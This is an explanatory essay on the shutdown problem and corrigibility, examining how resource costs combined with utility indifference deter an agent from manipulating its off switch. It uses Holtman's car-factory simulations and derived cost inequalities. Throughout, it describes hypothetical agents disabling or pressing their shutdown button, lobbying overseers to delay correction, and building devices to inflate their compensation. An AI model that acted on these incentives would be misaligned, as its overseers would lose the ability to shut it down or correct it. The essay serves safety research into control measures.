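# Resource costs as a deterrent to manipulative preparatory actions by AI agents

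## Why an agent might prepare to influence its own off switch

Researchers who study how to keep AI systems under human control often use a simple model in which an AI agent pursues a goal and the people responsible for it hold a button that shuts it down. The agent can have reasons to disable the button, talk people out of pressing it, or arrange for them to press it at a moment that suits its goal. Each of these is a preparatory step, meaning an action the agent takes before or alongside its task that changes whether or how people can control it. One proposed safeguard leaves these steps possible but arranges the agent's surroundings so that each one uses up resources the agent would rather put into the task.

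### The coin and the arm

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent for which a coin landing heads is worth 10 units and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the coin toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that will press the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent builds the arm when given a reward scheme meant to make it indifferent to the button.

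The arm acts only on the button and has no effect on the coin. The agent puts it in place before the toss, so this is a preparatory step. It is also manipulative, although it deceives nobody, because the button exists so that people can decide when the agent stops. Once the arm is there, the coin toss determines this instead, under a rule the agent picked to raise its own score.

Whether an agent does wrong by causing its own shutdown is disputed. In a 2024 statement of the problem, the philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that an agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its off switch. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, keeps the ban on preventing shutdown but drops the ban on causing it, because he does not assume that an agent should refrain from encouraging shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. That exception does not cover the agent with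 the coin, which is not heading for a catastrophe and arranges the press only to improve its score.

Soares and colleagues also apply the same reasoning to higher-stakes cases. The agent could take wild gambles after arranging to be shut down unless it gets the best outcome. An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things go badly, so that people will press the button. The agent would also want to remove any mechanism that stops it after good news. If that mechanism is the programmers' habit of stepping in at such moments, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

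### The button and the compensation

The model behind the story has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again after seeing which they chose. Until the programmers press the button, the agent maximises its baseline goal, which is their first attempt at writing down what they want. The button is there because that attempt may contain mistakes.

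Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the agent's reward. The reward should give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent a press or to cause one. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its baseline goal. They call an agent corrigible if it does not resist or manipulate people's attempts to correct it or switch it off.

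An agent that cares only about its baseline goal will usually want to stop people from pressing its off switch, because it achieves more while it is running. Its designers could reward it for shutting down, but the right amount is hard to set. If the reward is too low, the agent still prefers to keep running and will make some sacrifice to prevent a press. If the reward is too high, the agent prefers shutdown and may deliberately cause harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the switch. The right amount can also change. For example, if the agent wins the lottery, it has more to lose from a shutdown, and a fixed reward no longer makes up for the loss.

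Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had proposed that the agent work out the amount itself, which is the idea behind indifference methods. When people press the button, the agent receives a compensating reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned from then on, minus what it can still earn by shutting down as instructed. It therefore expects the same total whether or not people intervene, and until they press the button, it plans as though they never will. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, compares this to a project team that lists cancellation as a risk and then declares it out of scope. The team may know that management is thinking of ending the project, but its plan sets aside nothing for lobbying management to continue it.

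The agent with the coin was due this compensation and built the arm anyway, because Soares and colleagues set the amount at what the agent could expect to earn *given that no press occurs*. If the agent only watches the coin, the absence of a press carries no information about how the coin fell, and the expectation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin shows heads, so the expectation given no press is 10. The agent then earns 10 on heads and receives compensation worth 10 on tails. Soares and colleagues describe this as an incentive to "manage the news", because the agent acts as if committing to press the button after tails prevented tails.

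In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020, first released in 2019) calculates the compensation at the moment of the press, based on the situation at that time. In the coin example, an agent that has just lost the toss has nothing more to win from it, so it receives no compensation for it, and the expected total is 5 with or without the arm. The agent no longer gains anything from the arm, but it has no reason to leave it out either.

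### Steering and side effects

That leftover tie matters because an agent can manipulate people's control over it without caring whether the button is pressed. In the more familiar case, called steering, the agent wants a particular outcome, either pressed or not pressed, and acts to bring it about. Its steering gain is what it gains by making an intervention more or less likely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give an example of steering that involves no off switch. A robot at a concert venue hands out wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving guests who have wristbands. Staff check one guest in a hundred and penalise the robot if it got that guest wrong. The robot can expect about 0.50 units per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old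 enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke then add a corrective reward that cancels any gain at the bar from the robot's decisions at the door, and the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look.

Indifference also brings the steering gain for an off switch to zero, or close to it. Holtman found an exception in one of his models, where the compensation depends on how people would react to an agent that ignored their instructions. The corrected agent in that model sometimes lobbied to delay a change to its goal. He doubts that anyone can fully suppress this remaining incentive in every real case.

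In side-effect manipulation, the agent chooses an action for other reasons, and the action happens to change people's control. Suppose the agent must accept the arm if it takes the bet. An agent with Holtman's correction decides based only on the odds, and in his simulations it was willing to take the bet whenever the odds were even or better. The agent had no incentive to get the button pressed, but people were still left with a button that would go off by itself.

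Holtman's correction makes the agent indifferent to the signal that reaches its computing core, but not to the physical button that produces the signal. If the agent can use the button's parts to repair a broken sensor, it has a reason to take the button apart. The working sensor is a by-product gain, a benefit that the preparatory step adds to the baseline goal apart from its effect on interventions.

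Tuning the compensation does not help with this, because the compensation balances what the agent expects after a press against what it expects without one, and a by-product gain raises both sides equally. Soares and colleagues prove that under their own scheme, an agent given two actions takes whichever is better for the baseline goal, however slight the advantage and however badly the action damages its ability to shut down. Indifference stops the agent from spending resources to manipulate the button, but also from spending them to keep it working.

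*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on agents that learn their goals from people, shows that a slight advantage can decide whether an agent with a simple form of indifference lets people switch it off. The agent can either go through a state in which people may switch it off or find a way around that state. If the way around takes slightly more resources, the agent lets people switch it off. If the agent can put the button's parts to some other use, it does slightly better by avoiding that state.

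*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) recommends removing an agent's incentive to control things that are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a goal for, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent may still influence them by accident. The paper counts this as safe if they are stable, meaning that unsystematic influence does little damage. An off switch seems unlikely to meet that condition, since a single arm is enough to take the decision away from people.

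### Making the step use up resources

At the end of an appendix to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman briefly suggests discouraging the agent from building the arm by letting it take the same bet without one and making sure that building the arm takes significant resources. The agent doesn't value the arm itself, so even a small loss of resources gives it a reason not to build one. If the arm uses up one unit of what the agent could otherwise have earned, the coin toss is worth 4 with the arm and 5 without it.

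Both parts of the suggestion are necessary. The arm has to be a separable step, meaning that the agent can skip it and still get the full benefit of the bet. If the arm were inseparable from the bet, the resources it used would only add to those the bet required, and the agent would do both whenever the odds were good enough.

The suggestion also depends heavily on indifference. Under the compensation that Soares and colleagues tried, an arm costing one unit would reduce the agent's payoff from 10 to 9, still well above the 5 it gets by watching. The cost must exceed whatever the agent gains from the step, and a good compensation keeps the gain from steering small. *Human Control* (2023), a formal study of shutdown, proves that an indifferent agent will follow shutdown instructions under certain conditions, and a related requirement is among them: caution must cost the agent nothing. An agent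 that accepts no cost to preserve people's control behaves well only when good behaviour costs it no more than the alternative. A cost on the preparatory step helps to meet that condition.

A resource cost is the output an agent gives up, measured in the units of its baseline goal. In Holtman's running example, the agent manages a car factory, and any materials and machine time it uses to press or disable its button can't be used to make cars. The factory's reward doesn't need to include the button. The cost results from how engineers built the agent and the button, and the agent takes it into account because its reward already depends on how many cars it makes.

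To deter a behaviour with a penalty, a designer must write the penalty into the reward, which requires defining the behaviour and giving the agent a way to detect it. This is feasible for some behaviours. A sensor can register that a robot has broken a vase, and a camera system might recognise a robot holding back a person who is walking towards the controls. But Holtman argues that nobody can write a loophole-free measure of manipulation in general or build a sensor that detects it unambiguously, and that an agent with a great deal at stake will be strongly motivated to find the loopholes.

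Soares and colleagues object more broadly that a penalty leaves the agent's motive in place, so the agent searches for ways to influence people that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover. They consider a system that runs such a search dangerous even if its designers expect the search to fail, and they compare penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

The same objection would apply to resource costs if the agent still wanted something from the button, because it would then look for an arm that used fewer resources. An indifferent agent has no reason to look for one, unless the arm brings it some other benefit. This is the main advantage of combining indifference with resource costs. Designers still have to guess which steps an agent might take before they can attach resource costs to them. A step they overlook may use almost no resources, which would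 leave the agent with no preference between taking it and not taking it, or with a preference for taking it if it happens to be useful.

Holtman still sees a use for penalties. He suggests that the baseline goal could also define a "safety zone" around the agent's computing core and the hardware that receives the stop signal, with a negative reward as soon as any object enters. He treats the zone as an addition to the physical measures and accepts that the agent may find loopholes in its definition.

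## Theory: how large the cost must be

How much a preparatory step must cost depends on how much the agent would gain from it. Soares and colleagues give equations for calculating this cost, though they use them to find how large a reward an agent should receive for shutting down.

### Preventing a press

In the three-step model, let v be what the agent achieves for its baseline goal if it acts normally and nobody presses the shutdown button. Let c be the fixed reward the agent receives if people press the button and it obeys. The agent gets less than c if it ignores the press, so it always obeys.

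The agent can also manipulate people first, for instance by deceiving them or blocking the way to the button. This lowers the chance of a press by δ (delta), from p to p′. It also costs the agent χ (chi), so it achieves only v − χ if nobody presses the button.

Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the agent will choose manipulation if c is too low. In Theorem 2, they prove that it will pay to get the button pressed if c is too high. The proof of Theorem 1 compares two expected totals:

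- acting normally: (1 − p)v + pc
- manipulating people first: (1 − p′)(v − χ) + p′c

Manipulation therefore changes the agent's expected total by δ(v − c) − (1 − p′)χ. The agent gains v − c in the extra cases where it escapes a press, and it loses χ in every case where nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues solve this for c. If we solve it for χ instead, manipulation does not pay once

χ > δ(v − c) / (1 − p′)

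This rearrangement does not appear in their paper, and neither do the worked numbers in the rest of this section, which only illustrate it.

Suppose that carrying on is worth 100 units to the agent and that manipulation cuts the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 0.5 to 0.1. If being shut down is worth nothing to the agent, manipulation must cost more than 0.4 × 100 / 0.9 = 44.4 units to deter it, which is nearly half the value of carrying on. If being shut down is worth 95, a cost above 2.2 is enough. If it is worth 100, the agent is indifferent between shutdown and carrying on, so any cost above zero is enough.

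Indifference therefore makes a small cost sufficient, even if the indifference is only approximate. Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that if manipulation is costly, the reward for shutting down only needs to be close to the right amount, and that it must get closer as manipulation becomes less costly. In the example, a step that costs 10 units deters the agent as long as c is above 77.5.

The cost that designers need also has an upper limit. The reduction in the chance of a press can't exceed the chance that nobody presses the button afterwards, so δ / (1 − p′) is at most 1. A cost greater than v − c therefore deters an agent from preventing a press, whatever the probabilities. This limit is useful if the gap between v and c is 5 units, but if the gap is 100, a cost that large would use up everything the agent could have achieved.

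A lottery win like the one described earlier widens the gap. If v rises to 1,000 while c stays at 100, the same manipulation must cost more than 400 units, unless the agent recalculates its compensation and c rises too.

Thorstad points out that the value to an agent of continuing to run can also fall. An agent may take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing could end in catastrophe, and he expects that many agents would then prefer to be shut down. But this works only if the agent's goal covers what people are worried about. An agent that cares only about making cars would learn from the request that someone was likely to press the shutdown button, but it would have no reason to value the cars less.

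Thorstad also restates a theorem by Thornley that covers manipulation at no cost. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to press the button itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what happens after its choice. If it even very slightly prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably tries to prevent the press. The same follows from the inequality above, because when χ is zero, any positive gap between v and c makes prevention worthwhile.

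Any finite cost will fail if the gap is large enough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that to rule out evading a shutdown instruction, obeying it must be worth infinitely more than evading it. They propose giving the instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. Indifference closes the gap instead, so it needs no infinite deterrent. Strict priority also has drawbacks. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" would spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

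### Causing a press

If c is greater than v, the agent wants people to shut it down. Let δ now be the amount by which manipulation raises the chance of a press. The same working shows that manipulation does not pay once

χ > δ(c − v) / (1 − p′)

This condition is much harder to meet than the similar-looking one for preventing a press, because in this model the agent bears the cost only if nobody presses the button. Preventing a press therefore makes the agent more likely to bear the cost, and causing one makes it less likely.

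The table shows the cost needed to deter each kind of manipulation when v is 100 and the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent does nothing.

| Value of being shut down (c) | Cutting the chance of a press to 0.1 | Raising it to 0.9 | Raising it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 44.4 | none needed | none needed |
| 95 | more than 2.2 | none needed | none needed |
| 100 | anything above 0 | anything above 0 | no cost makes a difference |
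| 105 | none needed | more than 20 | no cost is enough |

If the agent can raise the chance of a press to 0.9, setting c 5 units too high requires a cost nine times as large as setting it 5 units too low. If the agent can raise the chance to 0.99, the cost required when c is 5 units too high must exceed 245 units, more than twice what the agent could achieve by carrying on. An action that makes the press certain costs the agent nothing, however many resources it uses.

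In the model, only the shutdown reward counts after a press, so the agent loses nothing by having wasted resources it needed for its baseline goal. It could therefore do a great deal of damage while pursuing its own shutdown. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, warns that such an agent may make major changes in the world so that neither its shutdown plan nor its backup plans can fail.

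The agent in Holtman's model does bear the cost, because it collects a reward at every time step. If it builds fewer cars while arranging a press, it loses the reward for those cars before the press happens. The compensation it receives for a press also depends on the situation at that moment, so it is lower if the agent has used up materials by then. The agent therefore bears the full cost whether or not people press the button, and the division by 1 − p′ is no longer needed.

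The compensation that Soares and colleagues tried is undefined when a button press is certain, because it depends on what the agent could expect without a press, and that case has zero probability. Holtman compares this to dividing by zero. His simulated agent could often predict a press with certainty, so he had to choose a value for the undefined amount. He used zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. He adds that no other constant would have worked.

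### Weighing the cost against the gain

A preparatory step can also be useful in itself, so the general rule needs one more term. The agent refrains from a step when

k > b + g

where k is the resource cost, b is the by-product gain and g is the steering gain. These are all expected amounts. In the example where being shut down is worth nothing, the steering gain is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. A χ of 44.4 comes to an expected cost of 40 units, because there is a 0.9 chance that the agent will have to bear it.

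The rule applies to good influence as well as bad. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that puts extra effort into making a new sub-agent obey the button, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is safe. This effort uses the agent's resources and makes a press less likely, so it has the same form as manipulation in their model, and a resource cost discourages both.

If k equals b + g, the rule doesn't determine what the agent does. Holtman's agent chooses one of its best actions, but he doesn't specify which one when several are equally good. In his simulations, if pressing or disabling the button had no effect on output, the agent could press it, disable it or leave it alone, and all three were equally good.

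Designers could add a rule for breaking ties. To make his proofs work, Holtman suggests that the agent could choose the shortest sequence of commands and break any remaining ties alphabetically. He doesn't offer this as a way to protect the button, though it would often have that effect, because leaving out a step usually shortens the sequence. But a tie-breaking rule only helps when the options are exactly equal. If pressing the button raises output by even a hundredth of a unit, the agent presses it. A resource cost of one unit would deter the agent whenever the gain is less than one unit.

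Hudson (2025) reaches a similar requirement by a different method in *Corrigibility Transformation*. The agent can refuse any change to its goal, including a shutdown, at no cost, so it has nothing to gain from a more expensive way of avoiding the change, such as a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Hudson then rewards each action as though the agent had refused, even if it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept a change, even if none comes, so the bonus gives it no reason to bring one about.

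The bonus breaks the tie between accepting and refusing changes, but not the tie between leaving the signal alone and disabling it for free. An agent that disables the signal can still collect the bonus by declaring itself willing to accept changes. Hudson therefore advises developers to set up the system for sending changes so that disrupting it always has at least a small cost. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may still prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else. In that case, the by-product gain exceeds the cost.

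The by-product gain, b, depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose the agent needs to repair a sensor, a working sensor is worth 3 units, and the agent can use parts from its off switch. If it has no other source of parts, b is 3, and taking the switch apart must cost more than 3 units to deter it. If it can fetch spare parts from a storeroom at a cost of 1 unit, it can gain 2 units without touching the switch, so b is only 1. If fetching them costs nothing, b is zero.

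A separable step has no by-product gain because the agent gets the full benefit of the accompanying action whether or not it takes the step, so that benefit cancels out of the comparison. If the agent is also indifferent, g is zero too, and any cost above zero is enough to deter the step. Designers still need that small cost because, without it, taking the step and skipping it are tied.

### Whether the agent will look for a way round

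In the equations, a penalty has the same effect as a resource cost, which is to lower what the agent achieves for its baseline goal when it manipulates people. Soares and colleagues note that an agent may resist shutdown even if its baseline goal penalises resistance. Their objection that a penalty leads the agent to look for loopholes might therefore apply to resource costs too.

Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers mistakenly gave it the wrong goal and may try to correct it. The agent wants them to believe it already has the goal they intended. If it is penalized for deception, it has a reason to search for unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that don't count as deception under the programmers' definition.

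Hudson describes how this could happen in a simple grid world, where an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. If designers penalise the agent for refusing the request, it detours to a button that prevents requests. If they instead reward it for accepting, it goes back to trigger requests on purpose. Penalising both refusal and the detour would work here, but in a more complex setting, designers may be unable to list every way of blocking a request, and the agent may notice one they missed.

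The objection is weak against a resource cost when the steering gain is zero. If influencing the off switch serves no other purpose, an indifferent agent could at best find a way to do it that uses no resources, which would leave the agent neither better nor worse off.

The agent may still interfere with the switch if doing so brings a side benefit. A designer can reduce this risk by raising the cost of interfering or by giving the agent another way to get the same benefit.

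When the steering gain is above zero, the objection does apply, and deterrence depends on the lowest-cost step the agent can find. Suppose the steering gain is 2 units and engineers have made sure that every step they know of costs at least 5. If another step costs 0.5, the agent would gain a net 1.5 units by taking it, and would be willing to spend up to that amount to find it. Raising the cost of the known steps from 5 to 50 would make no difference.

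Resource costs have one advantage over penalties. An agent can escape a penalty by finding a form of manipulation that the penalty's definition doesn't cover, even one that uses a lot of resources. To escape a resource cost, the agent must find a step that uses few resources, or that it believes does.

Holtman discovered a case of this kind while trying to prove that his own compensation worked. The calculation subtracts what the agent would earn after a press. The agent finds that amount by imagining a version of itself that has only the shutdown goal. Holtman realised that the agent could build a device that detects which goal is stored in its computing core and sabotages only the imagined version. This would reduce the amount subtracted and so increase the compensation, without ever harming the real agent. In his simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press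 to collect the extra compensation sooner.

One remedy he considers is to shield the core and surround it with noise, so that a device outside the shielding could hardly distinguish one goal from another. The possible gain g would then be tiny, and by the same rule the agent would not build a detector, because any detector would cost more than g.

Holtman doesn't find this remedy very satisfying, partly because the agent compares its own estimates of the cost and the gain. An agent with a mistaken understanding of physics might build a detector that could never work. Holtman prefers to change the compensation so that no such device can affect it, which removes the gain instead of outweighing it.

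The gain cannot always be removed completely. In Holtman's later model, the agent sometimes lobbied to delay a change to its goal, but only at certain levels of lobbying power. He also reports that the suppression of lobbying became more robust as the agent became more powerful. The cost needed to deter an agent therefore doesn't simply rise with its abilities, and a test at one level of power may not show how much is needed at another.

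## Simulation: the car factory and the button-pressing arm

Holtman developed his correction, its proofs and a computer simulation at the same time. The simulation can quantify what an agent gives up and what it gains by taking a preparatory step. Its main setting is the car factory mentioned earlier.

### The car factory

The factory runs for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. At first, people prefer petrol cars, so each one earns the agent 2 units, while an electric car earns 1. People gradually find out what is wrong with petrol cars, and if the agent doesn't interfere, they press a button at the end of the sixth step. After that, each new petrol car loses the agent 2 units, and an electric car still earns 1. Holtman suggests thinking of the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and of the units as profit margins.

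The agent can influence this decision by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and using the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The resource cost of lobbying is therefore one petrol car, or 2 units. A setting called lobbying power determines how many time steps one lobbying action moves the press. It stands for several things, including the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rules against lobbying, and the ability of people and their institutions to resist.

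The agent has nothing to learn, because it predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of the program that simulates its world. It chooses the plan with the highest total reward, counting each reward for 10% less with every step it has to wait. If several plans tie, the simulator prints all of them, so a reader can distinguish steps the agent rejects from steps that don't affect its total.

Holtman first ran the agent without any correction, at 15 levels of lobbying power between 0.1 and 5. It lobbied to delay the button press at every level, and stopped only when he set its lobbying power to zero.

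A cost of one car was too low to deter lobbying because delaying the press is worth much more. In each extra step before the press, the agent earns 20 units from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. Lobbying was worthwhile even when its influence was very weak. At a lobbying power of 0.1, one lobbying action should delay the press by a tenth of a step, which would be worth 1 unit. But in the printed run the press came a whole step later, apparently because it can only happen between steps.

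Holtman doesn't calculate how much lost production would deter the agent from lobbying, but his settings make it possible to work this out. If one lobbying action delays the button press by one step, the agent gains 10 units a step later, which it values at 9. To deter it, lobbying would have to reduce production by more than 4.5 petrol cars. If one action delays the press by five steps, the gain is about 37 units, and the loss would have to be more than 18 cars. The factory can only build ten in a step, so the agent would lobby even if that stopped production for the step.

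### Removing the gain from lobbying

Holtman then kept lobbying power at 0.6 and varied how much the agent earns per electric car after the press. At 2 units per car, the agent earns the same before and after the press, and it stopped lobbying. At 1.5 units or less, it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 or more, for an earlier one.

An error of half a unit per car adds up to 5 units per step, still more than the 2 units that lobbying costs. An error of a tenth of a unit would add up to only 1 unit per step, so the cost of lobbying should deter the agent. This would fit the earlier finding that a resource cost allows some error in the compensation, but Holtman only tested values half a unit apart.

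Designers would have to set this balance before they start the agent. If people chose the value when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about the value instead. Holtman's correction function, f_c, avoids both problems. It is the compensation described earlier, which the agent calculates at the moment of the press. In simplified notation,

f_c(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here x is the state of the world when people press the button. V_N is what an agent with the old rewards could earn from then on, and V_S is what an agent with the new rewards could earn. With f_c added, the agent's total is V_N, the same as if nobody had pressed the button.

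A three-step example in Holtman's later paper shows how the totals match. Holtman leaves the discount as a symbol, but with the 10% discount used above, three steps of petrol cars are worth 20 + 18 + 16.2 = 54.2 units. If people press the button after the first step, the agent earns 20 from petrol cars and then 9 + 8.1 from electric cars, for a total of 37.1. The compensation is (18 + 16.2) − (9 + 8.1) = 17.1, which brings the total back to 54.2.

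Holtman reran the factory simulation with f_c in place, at lobbying powers of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The agent never lobbied. It built petrol cars for six steps and switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

Lobbying still cost one car in these runs. If it had been free, runs with lobbying would have tied with runs without it, and the simulator would have printed both. At every level of lobbying power tested, the one-car cost was enough to deter the corrected agent but not the uncorrected one.

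In one test, the corrected agent could give up a step of production to build equipment that doubled its output of petrol cars. It did this even in the sixth step, just before the button press, and then never used the equipment. Holtman explains that the agent invests as though nobody will ever press the button, even though it knows exactly when they will.

A resource cost therefore deters the agent just as well when a press is close, but only if the preparatory step uses up something that matters for the old goal. The agent doesn't value machinery it will need only after the press, which is also why it neglects the upkeep of some safety equipment.

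### Pressing or disabling the button

An agent might also act on the button directly instead of lobbying people. Holtman gave the corrected agent two new options in the third time step, pressing the button or permanently disabling it. Either option multiplied the number of cars built in that step by a factor P_f. The factory normally earns 20 units per step from petrol cars, so a change of 0.01 in P_f is worth 0.2 units, or a tenth of a car.

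| P_f | Effect on that step's reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.4 units | leaves the button alone |
| 0.99 | −0.2 units | leaves the button alone |
| 1.00 | none | leaves it alone, presses it or disables it |
| 1.01 | +0.2 units | presses it or disables it |
| 1.02 | +0.4 units | presses it or disables it |

This matches the earlier rule, k > b + g. When the steering gain is zero, the agent's choice changes exactly where the cost equals the by-product gain.

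If the agent presses the button in the third step, it stops building petrol cars three steps early, but if it disables the button, it builds them until the factory closes. The corrected agent is indifferent between the two outcomes, yet a difference of a tenth of a car is enough to make it take control of the button away from people.

Holtman didn't run this test on the uncorrected agent, but his settings suggest that it would disable the button whatever the value of P_f. Disabling the button would let the agent build petrol cars for 19 more steps, which is worth about 57 units to it in the third step, while producing nothing in that step would lose it at most 20 units.

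Holtman concludes that designers must keep P_f below 1. He expects this to be fairly easy in most cases, because designers can build the agent and the button so that pressing or disabling the button takes substantial physical resources. He also describes a button that responds only to signed messages, a design discussed later. The simulation shows only how the agent responds once pressing the button takes resources. It doesn't test whether such measures work, because Holtman chose the value of P_f himself.

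Holtman's claim that his agent is corrigible depends heavily on this part of the design. He proves that, under certain conditions, the agent acts exactly like an agent with only the old rewards before the button press, and exactly like one with only the new rewards afterwards. This covers two of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set. For the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press, he relies on physical measures that keep P_f below 1, and he assumes that the old rewards give the agent no separate reason to touch the button.

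### The arm

In the simulated version of the coin example, the agent builds the arm and then gambles in a single action. If it wins, it builds 20 cars in that step instead of 10. If it loses, it builds none, and the arm presses the button. Building the arm uses no resources. Holtman switched lobbying off, made the action available only in the third step, and tried probabilities of winning from 0.3 to 0.7.

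| Chance of winning | No correction | Compensation based on Soares and colleagues | f_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | doesn't gamble | gambles | doesn't gamble |
| 0.4 | doesn't gamble | gambles | doesn't gamble |
| 0.5 | doesn't gamble | gambles | either |
| 0.6 | doesn't gamble | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The agent with f_c ignores the arm and considers only the odds. The gamble yields 20 cars times the chance of winning, and normal production yields ten, so the two are equal at a win chance of 0.5.

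The uncorrected agent also takes the early press into account. If it loses the gamble, it has to build electric cars instead of petrol cars in the next three steps and gives up about 24 units. On these figures, it should gamble only if its chance of winning is above roughly 0.69, which matches the simulation.

At a win chance of 0.6, the agent with f_c builds the arm and the uncorrected agent does not. The uncorrected agent refrains only because it prefers to avoid an early press, and the correction removes this preference. The preference is a poor safeguard, because it also made the uncorrected agent lobby against the press in the earlier runs.

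Holtman's remedy is to make the arm take resources to build and to make the same gamble available without it. He argues that this would stop the agent from building the arm, but he doesn't simulate it. In all his runs with the arm, building it took no resources and the gamble was available only with the arm.

With a 0.7 chance of winning, the gamble yields 14 cars on average, 4 more than normal production. If the agent can't gamble without the arm, the arm must cost more than 4 cars to deter it. An arm that costs 3 cars leaves the agent with 11 on average, so it builds the arm and gambles. If the arm costs 5 cars, the agent would average only 9, fewer than the 10 from normal production, so it does neither. People then keep control of the button, but the factory misses out on a gamble that would have raised its expected output by 4 cars.

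If the agent can gamble without the arm, any cost is enough to deter it from getting one. If the arm costs a tenth of a car, for example, the agent expects 14 cars without it and 13.9 with it. The agent still takes the gamble, and people still control the button.

Separating the arm from the gamble also means that the same small cost works at any odds, so designers don't need to know them. When the two come together, the arm must cost more than 2 cars if the chance of winning is 0.6, and more than 8 if it is 0.9. Designers who can't predict what opportunities the agent will find would then have to set the cost high enough for the best of them.

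Holtman's proof supports the remedy even without a simulation. Before the button is pressed, the corrected agent acts like an agent with only the old rewards, and that agent prefers 14 cars to 13.9. But the proof holds only if the agent keeps its reward function intact, the function gives the same result whichever version of the agent uses it, and nothing in the outside world responds to which reward function is stored in the agent's core. Whether the agent can find the gamble without an arm attached is a separate question that depends on its surroundings.

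The figures also depend on the agent caring only about average output. Holtman notes that his agent would risk all its production on a bet that could quadruple it if the chance of winning were slightly above 25%. Most people would refuse that bet, and he suggests that a more elaborate agent could value predictable output. Such an agent would also value the gamble with the arm less, so a smaller cost attached to that gamble would deter it.

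### When the agent pays anyway

In some of Holtman's simulations, the agent took a preparatory step even though the step used up resources. In each case, the agent could still gain from influencing the button press.

A small error in the compensation can bring back lobbying. In one run, Holtman gave the agent only 90% of f_c so that it would take some account of what would happen after the button press and avoid building a second petrol line that nobody could stop. The agent built a line that could be stopped, but it also started to lobby again.

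Some rough arithmetic suggests why. With two lines, the factory earns 40 units per step under the old rewards, and 10 under the new ones once the second line has stopped. A tenth of the difference is 3 units, more than the 2 units that lobbying costs. With one line, the difference is 10 units and a tenth of it is 1 unit, so the same cost should have deterred the agent. A designer who tested the agent before it expanded could therefore conclude that the cost was high enough, when it would be too low once the agent had a second line.

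Another version of the compensation accidentally included a bonus. Holtman simplified the formula from Soares and colleagues to avoid dividing by zero, but it still calculated the agent's rewards from one step before the press. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, those cars counted as +18 under the old rewards and −18 under the new ones. Subtracting the new value from the old gave the agent 36 extra units at the press.

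Because of the discount, this bonus is worth more to the agent the sooner it arrives. Receiving it one step earlier is worth about 4 units, and lobbying costs 2 units. At a lobbying power of 1 or more, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. At 0.5, one lobbying action brings the bonus forward by only half a step, which is worth about 2 units, and the agent didn't lobby.

The agent gave up much more in the case Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage, described earlier, in which a device raises the compensation by sabotaging an imagined agent that has only the new rewards. The device violates an assumption Holtman's proof relied on, that the world treats every version of the agent alike.

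The agent built the device at every lobbying power shown, from 0.6 to 1.5, even though it had to interrupt car production to do so. It loses 20 units if it misses a full step of production. If people press the button after the sixth step and the device stops the imagined agent from building any cars at all, the compensation rises by about 86 units. Even after discounting, this increase is far more than the agent loses by building the device.

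Making the device somewhat more expensive would not have helped much, so the shielding and noise described earlier reduce its gain instead. This works because the two versions of the agent behave identically after the press, so a device could tell them apart only by measuring what happens inside the computing core. Any detector would then cost more than it gained, and the agent would have no reason to build one unless a flawed model of physics led it to expect a larger gain.

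Holtman prefers the revised compensation, in which the imagined version keeps the original reward function in its core, so the device has nothing to detect.

The last case comes from the second toy world in Holtman's 2020 paper. People still update the agent's rewards after six steps if it doesn't lobby them. If it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars for three more steps, they conclude that it is faulty and attack the factory, destroying the machinery for petrol cars. The agent can lobby to delay the attack as well as the update.

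The corrected agent obeys the update, so the attack happens only in its calculations. To calculate V_N, the agent models a version of itself that ignores the update and whose factory people attack, which lowers the compensation. Delaying the update also delays this hypothetical attack, and each step of delay is worth up to 10 units to the agent. Holtman found that, at certain levels of lobbying power, the agent gave up cars to lobby for a later update.

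The incentive disappeared at higher levels of lobbying power, probably because the imagined agent can then fend off the attack by itself. V_N therefore falls very little, and the real agent has less to gain from a delay. Lobbying used up one car in every run, so the runs don't show how many cars it would have had to use up to deter the agent at the levels in between.

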